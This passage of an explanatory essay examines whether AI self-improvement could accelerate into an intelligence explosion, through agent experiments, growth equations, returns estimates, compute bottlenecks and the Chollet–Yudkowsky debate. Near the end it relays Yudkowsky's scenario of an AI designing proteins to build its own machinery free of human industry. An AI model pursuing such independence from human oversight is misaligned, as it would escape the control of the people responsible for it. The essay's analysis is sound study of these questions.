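The team then gave the evolved improvers an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvers to prevent further development and allowed 50 attempts to build a better grader. The typical result was 0.63, while the original improver stayed at 0. When the team moved only the improver, without the agent that had reviewed papers, the result was still 0.62. This is good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements in general. Among other things, the improvers had built themselves a record of past scores and a memory. One memory entry recorded that a correction had gone too far and the latest version accepted 94%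 of papers, so the next should be stricter.

The advantage didn't keep growing. When both kinds of improver could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved ones reached 0.64 and the original reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience gave the system a head start but didn't clearly improve its final result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement.

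*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. After one round of improvement, the same system went through another round with either the original improver or a rewritten one, on the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2, about 50% more. Over a longer series of rounds, gains fell to 1.5 points or less at round four without the rewriting and at round five with it, so the rewriting added one useful round.

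### Do such experiments always level off?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that every experiment designed to test recursive self-improvement has shown modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. His main example is OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose scores, he says, stop rising after a few extra steps of reasoning. But a model that reasons for longer about a question hasn't changed itself, so this isn't a test of self-modification.

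He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose several times over. Those gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%, so the decline is weak evidence that research is getting harder.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had contradicted the literal claim six months earlier, since it was still producing new best agents after round 56. *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) gives another counterexample. An AI agent had to train a model to map land from images, with only six labelled tiles and 4,194 unlabelled ones. It trained a first model on the six, used that model to label the rest, trained a new model on all of them and repeated the process. The score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the real ones, rose in each of eight generations, from 56.7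 to 61.9. The agent also wrote scripts that ran the last generation without it. But only the mapping model improved, not the agent that designed the process.

The evidence better supports a milder version of El Louadi's claim, that gains from self-improvement usually shrink. *CoEvoBench* (2026) examined 28 runs in which AI agents had improved on a starting system, and the first gain was the largest in 25 of them. Jiang Zhang and colleagues note that models which revise answers using only their own criticism usually stop improving within a few rounds, and sometimes get worse. Systems with a reliable outside test can improve for more than "one or two cycles", but their gains usually shrink too.

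### The introspection threshold

Jiang Zhang and colleagues think these loops fade because the systems lack a good enough model of themselves. They draw on John von Neumann, who noticed in the 1940s that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can produce offspring as complex as they are. He argued that a machine above some critical level of complexity could do the same if it carried a description of itself that it could copy and follow.

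A program can contain a full description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. For example, anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes:"*

A theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene extends the trick. For any computable operation f that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps (otherwise the simulation might never finish), evaluates the result, and modifies the program's code accordingly. The theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to itself. They call its ability to simulate itself introspection, and conjecture that only a system that starts with this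 structure can keep improving itself without human help.

The mathematics shows that such programs exist, but not that they become more capable. That depends on how well they evaluate and modify themselves. The mathematics also provides no way to measure how close a given AI is to the threshold. Zhang and colleagues judge that current LLMs have only partial introspection, and the evidence they review is mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on that behaviour. In another, models predicted their own grammar judgements no better than similar models did.

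A system may need less self-knowledge than the conjecture requires. Engineers can't say what each weight in a model does, yet they improve models by changing training code and data, which they can read. An AI with access to the same files could do this too. Zhang and colleagues allow that a self-description doesn't have to list every weight, so a training program and its data might be enough. The system would then test a change by training a model, which is slow but doesn't require simulating the system's own weights.

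There is more direct evidence for an ordinary threshold of competence. STOP was an early scaffold that rewrote itself while its model stayed fixed. According to *Dalek* (2026), STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Premise 5 requires roughly this sort of threshold. But GPT-4 was already above this threshold in 2023, and it produced a better scaffold without setting off an intelligence explosion.

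### Why a fixed model runs out

The simplest explanation for shrinking gains is that most of these systems never change the model. A scaffold can help a model use its abilities better, for example by showing it the right file or letting it try again, but it can't help much with problems the model never gets right.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. On each attempt, the model has a 30% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, a 2% chance on each of another 20, and no chance on the remaining 40. With one attempt per task, it solves about 12. If the scaffold allows ten attempts per task and always picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, the total rises to about 43. A hundred attempts raise it to about 57, and it can never exceed 60. The first tenfold increase in attempts adds about 30 tasks, the second adds about 15, and all further attempts together add fewer than three.

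Besides repeating attempts, real scaffolds can break a problem into easier parts, which may make some of the impossible tasks solvable. But the same model has to think of these improvements, so good ideas are also likely to become scarcer. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot show how much the model matters. Eighty rounds of self-modification raised the agent's score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%, while the original agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

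A scaffold can contain any program, including one that trains a better model. Jenny Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a future direction, but such a system would no longer be changing only its scaffold. A little evidence suggests that changing the model as well works better. In the longer development that *CoEvoBench* examined, only two versions after the early gains beat the best one so far. Both times, the AI researcher had first revised the scaffold and then retrained the model to use it. A system that does this may be able to keep improving for longer, but each such round has to wait for a training run.

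## When does self-improvement speed up without limit, and when does it fade?

Premise 3 depends on how the size of the gains and the time they take change together. Researchers usually study this with one short equation.

### One equation, three outcomes

Let A stand for a system's ability on some scale. The standard equation for self-improvement is

dA/dt = kA^r.

The left side is the speed at which ability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much a rise in ability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, a system twice as able improves twice as fast. It improves less than twice as fast if r is below 1, and more than twice as fast if r is above 1.

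A savings account with a fixed interest rate has an r of 1, because doubling the balance doubles the interest. As the balance grew, r would be below 1 if the bank cut the rate and above 1 if it raised the rate.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. All three systems below start out improving at the same speed.

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
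| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 1, ability doubles every 8.3 months forever. With r = 0.8, the first doubling takes 8.9 months and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. Ability keeps rising and reaches 1,024 by year 15, but self-improvement fades in the sense that the growth rate has by then fallen to a quarter of its initial value.

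With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes 7.8 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. Because the times shrink by a constant percentage, their total is finite, and infinitely many doublings fit into exactly five years. If r were only slightly above 1, such as 1.01, they would take 100 years.

A curve of this kind can fit past data and still predict the future wrongly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites one, with r = 2, that Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

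### Where does r come from?

Most recent work on AI gets r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two people who search a house for lost keys will sometimes look in the same drawer, so they don't find the keys twice as fast as one person would. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

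The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones are used up. If β is 0.4, each doubling of technology cuts technology's growth rate under a fixed staff by about 24%. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model therefore always fades.

AI changes this because better software also means more researchers. Let C be the compute that runs the AI researchers, and let A now be their efficiency, the amount of research they do per unit of compute. The workforce L is then C times A, and the equation becomes

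dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If compute stays fixed, the same growth equation applies, with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, but new ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.76. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 15%. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, r is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%.

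The AI researchers in this model become cheaper to run but not more intelligent. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence, and would presumably do some of both.

Papers on this subject define r in two ways, so their numbers are easy to confuse. Chan and colleagues define it as λ divided by β, while Ord defines it differently. Both versions exceed 1 in the same cases, but when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 in Chan and colleagues' version and 1.2 in Ord's. From here on, "returns ratio" means λ divided by β.

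A company could also weaken the loop on purpose by giving its AI researchers other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues calculate that moving a constant share of them only delays the point at which capability becomes infinite. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), moving half of the workforce would make the wait about 2.6 times as long. Slowing growth to an ordinary exponential would require moving a larger share as capability rises, reaching 47% when the software is ten times as good as today's and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

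### What changes when improvement comes in steps?

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a system got slightly better every second and immediately used the gain. In a real loop, each round of improvement takes some time, called the generation time, before the next round can build on it. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own speaker. The sound must travel back to the microphone before the speaker can repeat it more loudly, so if they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. We can ignore steps that short, but not steps of several months.

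If the earlier system with r = 1.2 can use its gains only every six months, it adds half of 1^1.2 in the first half-year and goes from 1 to 1.5. In the second half-year it adds half of 1.5^1.2 and reaches 2.3. After ten steps, at year five, it reaches about 370 instead of infinity. It reaches about 2,900 at year six and 42,000 at year seven.

This is still faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because by any given date the system has taken a finite number of steps and each has added a finite amount. A larger r doesn't change this. Ord shows that no rate of gain per step is enough to make growth infinite by a given date if the generation time is fixed or can't fall below some minimum.

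Infinite growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A thousand rounds would take about 7.5 years and a million about 14.4. The total grows without limit, so the rounds are not shortening fast enough. Suppose instead that the first round takes six months and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of rounds would then fit within five years.

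By Ord's theorem, a system's ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The gains don't have to grow. In the example where each round is 10% shorter than the last, adding one point of ability per round would be enough. But the 51st round would have to take less than a day and the 81st less than an hour, including any training and testing. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

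Doubling time can be misleading because it depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain. Between years six and seven, the system with six-month steps doubles about every three months, and its doubling time keeps falling towards zero. But its generation time stays at six months, so it won't reach infinity in a finite time.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a continuous equation in which each gain takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce. Any such delay prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it doesn't rule out an explosion in the ordinary sense. If the delay is three months and the returns ratio is 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had improved a hundredfold would reach ten thousandfold after 6.4 months and a hundred millionfold after another 6.4.

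Ord also finds that some continuous equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. In dA/dt = A log A, for example, a system that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one year and 24 million after two. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. Such cases are rare in continuous models, and even a small amount of duplicated effort would prevent them. When improvement comes in steps, however, this kind of growth becomes the normal result.

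### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which each step is shorter than the last. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … add up to four years, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

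Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also took money into account. He assumed that the price of computing halved every four years with human researchers alone, and would halve in two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The time until the infinity depended on how much people spent on the artificial ones. It was 4.6 years if a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the entire human field had. With a tenth of that budget it was 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it was 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

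Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He expected the research community to be at least 100 times as large after 11 years.

His equations leave out β, since they let a workforce of a given size keep halving the price at the same rate forever. Ord points out that faster chips have required more and more researchers and money. New chips also need factories, which faster thinking alone doesn't build. The story fits software somewhat better, because a more efficient model can take less time to train as well as less compute to run, though some minimum training time probably remains.

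In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff suggested a reason why λ might be above 1. Human scientists share ideas through speech, which is slow and leaves out much of what they know. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail, so a machine twice as big might do more than twice as much research. λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's model, but Chan and colleagues use a central estimate of 1.40. If AI researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, the loop could accelerate even when the difficulty of finding ideas rises fairly quickly.

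### How would an explosion end?

If generation times have a minimum, an explosion would probably go as Ord expects, with a period of acceleration, then steady but much faster exponential growth, then a plateau.

Suppose each generation is 50% more able than the last. If a generation takes one year, ability grows by 50% a year. If AI cuts that time to one month, ability grows 130-fold a year. Growth is faster than exponential only while the generation time is falling. The speedup comes entirely from shorter generations, so the system doesn't need to get better at making each improvement.

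The fast exponential can't continue for long either. One simple way to add a ceiling, which Ord borrows from the study of populations, is to replace the growth equation for r = 1 with

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the second term reduces growth by only 1%, so someone measuring progress would hardly notice it. At half of K it reduces growth by half, and at K growth stops. If ability started at 1, grew 130-fold a year and had a ceiling of 1,000, it would reach about 600 after a year and a half and about 940 after two years. Up to about the first year, its progress would look much the same as that of a system with a ceiling of a billion.

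The standard models can't show whether such a ceiling exists or where it is. Under the original equation, even a system with r = 0.8 eventually passes every level of ability. Ord notes that this result comes from the equation's mathematical form, which researchers chose largely for convenience. A real system could run out of possible improvements, or become so large and complicated that nobody, including the system itself, could improve it further.

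Change could be very disruptive without infinite or even accelerating growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else happened, every year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### What does A measure?

Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and therefore about what A should measure. François Chollet, for example, thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system with many skills isn't necessarily very intelligent. Even people who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent may have no way to say how much more.

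Chess ratings show that the same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the measure. A 400-point advantage gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every four years, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about ten every four years. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing about chess makes one of them the right one.

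So a choice of scale can create or hide an apparent explosion, but it can't always hide growth to infinity in a finite time. In the first example with r = 1.2, ability is 3,125 at year 4, about 300 million at year 4.9 and about 30 trillion at year 4.99. On a scale that counts powers of ten, those values are 3.5, 8.5 and 13.5, but ability still goes to infinity at year five. Ord shows that if growth without limit on one scale means growth without limit on another, ability reaches infinity at the same time on both.

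Some scales lack this property. Suppose a system's time between mistakes grows from 10 hours to 100, then to 1,000. Its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from about 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the time between mistakes became infinite, the success rate would only reach 100%, and the tasks could still be easy ones.

A popular measure of AI progress has the same weakness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model never fails at the kinds of computer task in METR's collection. The model might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

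"Effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, could mislead in a similar way. Recent progress has relied heavily on training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. With unlimited effective compute, a system might excel at these problems but remain mediocre at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

### Could anyone tell that an explosion had started?

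Suppose a good measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would keep speeding up, but ability would stay finite at every date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out infinite growth, because that depends on how the system behaves later. A returns ratio above 1 today is some evidence of an explosion, but he would also look at how the ratio is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

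Detecting acceleration is easier than predicting infinite growth, but it also takes time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the normal pace and knows exactly what acceleration would look like. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the observer needs to see eight or nine of them to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% risk of error. By then, only about a tenth of the expected time to infinity remains. If each improvement adds just 1%, the observer needs to see about 130, but roughly 60% of the time remains.

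These figures assume a returns ratio of 1.386 and no delay. A real observer, who sees published models and papers rather than every improvement, would do worse on this record alone. Still, the comparison shows that progress in small steps is much easier to catch early than progress in large ones.

### What are the returns today?

Researchers estimate the returns ratio by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If effort doubles and efficiency also doubles, the ratio is 1. Chan and colleagues rely on central estimates from 2025 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. An earlier estimate for computer chess was 0.83.

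These estimates treat research as a single quantity, so they imply that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace any researcher. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, estimated the returns to capability and efficiency separately in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, an explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

Suppose AI writes a newspaper's articles and people edit them. If the AI becomes a thousand times as efficient but gains no new capabilities, the paper can still print only as much as people can edit. If the AI instead learns to edit, design pages and sell advertising but becomes no more efficient, the same computers have to do more kinds of work, and each kind of work gets a smaller share of them.

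The first limit can be tight. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well some research tasks can substitute for others, even with unlimited compute, automating half of all tasks raises research output at most sixfold, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold.

To measure efficiency gains, he estimates how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling. His main source is the price of running openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the models' efficiency rose 3.22-fold a year. He combines this with three estimates from the training of AI models and gets an average logarithmic growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff at leading laboratories grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are therefore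 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

To estimate capability returns, he needs to know how quickly the share of research that only people can do is shrinking. Nobody has measured this directly, so he uses METR's time horizon instead. It doubled every 131 days from 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He estimates from the time people took on METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. He then divides the resulting rate by the growth in staff and adjusts for how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

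Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for the inputs.

| Returns | Central estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with either an explosion or fading progress. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, which was true in 80% of the simulations.

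The efficiency estimate depends heavily on the source. The science test alone would give returns of about 1.4. One of the training estimates, which counts only innovations that help equally at every scale, would give about 0.1. It comes from the research by Gundlach and colleagues that attributes most past gains to innovations that help more in bigger training runs. If that pattern holds, efficiency could improve much more slowly while compute stays fixed, as it would in an explosion driven by software alone.

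The capability estimate is less certain than it looks. To estimate how much research consists of long tasks, Tadepalli fits a curve to only 15 METR tasks, the ones that took people more than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours, while a real research project can take months. When he includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. With his other inputs unchanged, that would lower the capability returns to about 1.4.

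How far returns exceed 1 also matters. In this model, with returns of 1.07, each doubling of the total research done so far eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5%, so it would take about 47 doublings for progress to become ten times as fast. With returns of 1.9, it would take fewer than four. The central estimate therefore technically implies an explosion, but possibly one too gradual to give much support to premise 5.

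Li and colleagues show how this affects the predicted timing. They use the 90% interval for the returns ratio that Chan and colleagues cite, 0.727 to 2.094, and assume that software would otherwise double in quality every 4.5 months. In their illustration, the ratio is above 1 in 74% of cases. Half of those reach infinity within 17.3 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. A small change in the ratio, which is uncertain, can therefore move a predicted explosion from next year to the next decade.

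Tadepalli's model could underestimate an explosion, because it never reaches full automation and treats an AI with better research judgement than any person's as only a more efficient one. But it also ignores the compute that experiments need, which could make it overestimate an explosion. Whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute is one of the main disputes about premise 4.

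Better data would narrow the range considerably. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The companies hold much of the relevant information. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, because outsiders need those figures to estimate the returns properly.

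## Can a system learn about the world fast enough?

A system that improves its learning method doesn't yet know anything new about chemistry, markets or computer chips. Under premise 4, it could learn about them quickly because data, experiments and hardware would not hold it back for long. Two well-known critics of the intelligence explosion think the argument fails at this premise.

### A better learner still has to learn

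In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. Like Byrnes, he thinks the cortex repeats one general learning method many times, so he accepts something close to premise 1. But he rejects a sudden takeoff because a system with such a method would still have to acquire the content of its model.

Jeff Hawkins says in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people learn mostly by moving around and handling things. You learn a new house by walking from room to room and opening the doors, and a new phone app by pressing things and seeing what happens.

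On this view, even a far more capable machine would have to learn its model of the world through observation and experiments, which take time. Suppose a machine can learn what a house is like from one visit where a person needs five. It still has to make that visit, and if the house is on Mars, the journey takes months.

However, Hawkins thinks the movement can also be virtual, as when a system on the internet moves by following links. Such a system could explore as fast as its connection allows, so his objection is much weaker for anything a machine can learn online.

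According to a reader's notes on *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins makes the broader argument that no machine could surpass people in every field, because people can do so many things and knowledge changes constantly. The reader replies that a machine that learned much faster than people wouldn't need to master every rare language. The reader seems right, since an intelligence explosion requires great ability at AI research, not at everything.

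### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded.

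Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged across all possible problems. He adds that a human brain is specialised for being human, and doubts that it would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus.

Yudkowsky answers that the theorem counts every conceivable world equally, including worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one of those. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses an old rule by which, after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

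(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, the rule gives 151/227, or about 67%. The first predictor does slightly better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but the rule soon does better with almost any other coin. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, she notices the pattern, whereas the rule only gives heads a probability of about a third. So one learner can be more general than another without being good at every possible problem.

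This is a good answer to the theorem, but the same example also supports Hawkins. Yudkowsky estimates that the rule needs a couple of hundred flips to settle near 73%. A more intelligent observer who knew nothing else about the coin could hardly do better, because each flip carries limited information. She would need a few minutes if the coin landed once a second, but more than six months if it landed once a day.

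Chollet's next argument is about upbringing. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few intellectual challenges. He concludes that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more today than a smart person does.

Yudkowsky thinks this confuses what evolution happened to build with what is possible. Human children have always grown up around other people, so their brains could evolve to depend on them, and there was no selection pressure to develop without them. Similarly, the visual cortex needs light during childhood to develop properly. An engineer could still design a system without these needs, just as engineers build cars although no animal has evolved wheels.

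Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve all its great problems. Yudkowsky replies that humans are too similar to one another for this to reveal much. Albert Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast, and it couldn't have contained much new machinery. If an ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour any of the genes strongly. He adds that someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have used Chollet's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that no ape would ever reach the Moon.

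Chollet thinks that a whole civilisation builds AI and that no single mind could take over that work. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who had agreed on their moves in an online forum. He argues that people pool their thinking badly because speech is slow. But in that game, both sides could already see everything they needed to know. A scientist competing with the rest of science also has to find new facts, and a thousand laboratories are often much better at that than one.

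Chollet's last main argument, the closest to premise 4, is that when one part of a system improves, other parts hold it back, so improvement tends to be linear. He thinks physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy. He also points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people kept finding ways around shortages. But the economy takes decades to double, so the example shows that people get past bottlenecks eventually, but not that an AI would do so in weeks.

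Yudkowsky's strongest point is that proving that a system needs some experience doesn't prove that it needs a lot. It could need three days or three decades. But his examples don't show that three days would be enough. How much it needs depends on what it is trying to learn.

### Three kinds of knowledge

A system can learn some things by computing alone. AlphaGo learned the board game Go from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. AlphaZero then used much the same method for chess and shogi.

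These programs could learn so fast because their designers gave them the rules. The rules specify exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. A simulated game of Go is therefore a real game of Go, and the program can play as many as its hardware allows. A simulated kitchen, however, may not match a real one. If the simulated cups are slightly too light, a robot that trains there will practise a grip that fails with real cups.

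Mathematics and programming share some of this advantage. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests without waiting for results from the outside world. But a program can pass its tests and still do something its users didn't want, because the tests cover only what somebody thought to check.

Yudkowsky asks why an "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake human science as easily as AlphaGo Zero overtook human Go. One reason is that science has no complete set of rules that a computer can run with little computation. Physicists know the equations that govern the molecules in a living cell, but no computer can solve them exactly for a whole cell. Biologists usually have to test a new drug to find out what it does in the body.

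Other knowledge already exists in books, papers and databases, and an AI can read these much faster than any person. It may also find things in them that nobody has noticed. Newton's law of gravity, for example, explained planetary orbits that astronomers had already recorded. But more data of the same kind won't necessarily reveal the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and it still didn't learn Newton's law.

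Records also leave things out. Yudkowsky writes that people in 1517 could not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He uses this example to show how strange the plans of a superior intelligence might look. It also shows a limit of reading, because a genius with every book of 1517 would still have had to measure some gases to discover that relationship.

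Learning is slowest when it requires new physical experiments. Suppose a learner needs a million trials and can run 1,000 at once. If each trial is a simulated game that takes one second, the learner finishes in about 17 minutes. If each trial is a plant that takes three months to grow, the learner needs 250 years. A better learning method can save much of that time, since a learner that needs only a thousandth of the trials would finish in a single three-month round. But even the best method can't make the plants grow faster, and if a second experiment depends on the result of the first, the learner has to wait six months.

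Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could avoid much of this waiting by designing proteins and using them to build its own biological machinery, so that it no longer depended on human industry. The AI would have to predict how new proteins behave. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins very well, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. An AI can sometimes replace experiments with calculation once it has enough experimental results to learn from.

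Because of these differences, a system that improved itself mainly through computation could become superhuman at programming and mathematics before it became superhuman at medicine or chip-making. Hawkins's objection is therefore a stronger argument against AI suddenly surpassing people at everything than against AI suddenly surpassing them at AI research.

### Can more thinking replace compute?

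AI research resembles Go in that it happens mostly inside computers. But testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes compute. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers couldn't run large experiments. How much they would speed up progress depends on how well extra thinking can make up for the experiments they couldn't run.

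Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much buyers change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is 2, a company that wants the same research for the least money will use four times as much compute per researcher (2²). If it is 0.5, the company will use about 1.4 times as much (2^0.5). If it is zero, the company won't change the mix, just as people buy equal numbers of left and right shoes whatever each one costs.

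Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula to combine the two inputs:

F = ( γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here F is the effective research effort, K is the compute for research and L is the amount of thinking by people or AI. σ (sigma) is the elasticity, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

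Suppose K and L both start at 1, γ is one half, and the company adds AI researchers but no compute. The table shows the resulting research effort.

| Elasticity | With 100 times the thinking | With 10,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double, even with infinitely many researchers. Effort has a ceiling at any elasticity below 1, but not at 1 or above.

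Whitfill and Wu put this research effort into a version of Jones's model to see when growth would accelerate with a fixed amount of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, as in the model without compute for experiments. If the elasticity is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ has to be larger than β. With the earlier values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and with γ = 0.5, growth would accelerate in the first case but fade in the second, where (1 − γ)λ is only 0.3.

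If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. A fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so they think an explosion driven by software alone depends largely on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

### Opposite answers from the same data

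Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

Their first model treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, thinking can replace compute fairly easily, and an explosion is possible if λ is greater than β.

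In their second model, researchers need experiments close in size to the best current AI models, and such experiments need more compute as the models grow. This gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the difference from zero is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the elasticity is about zero, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

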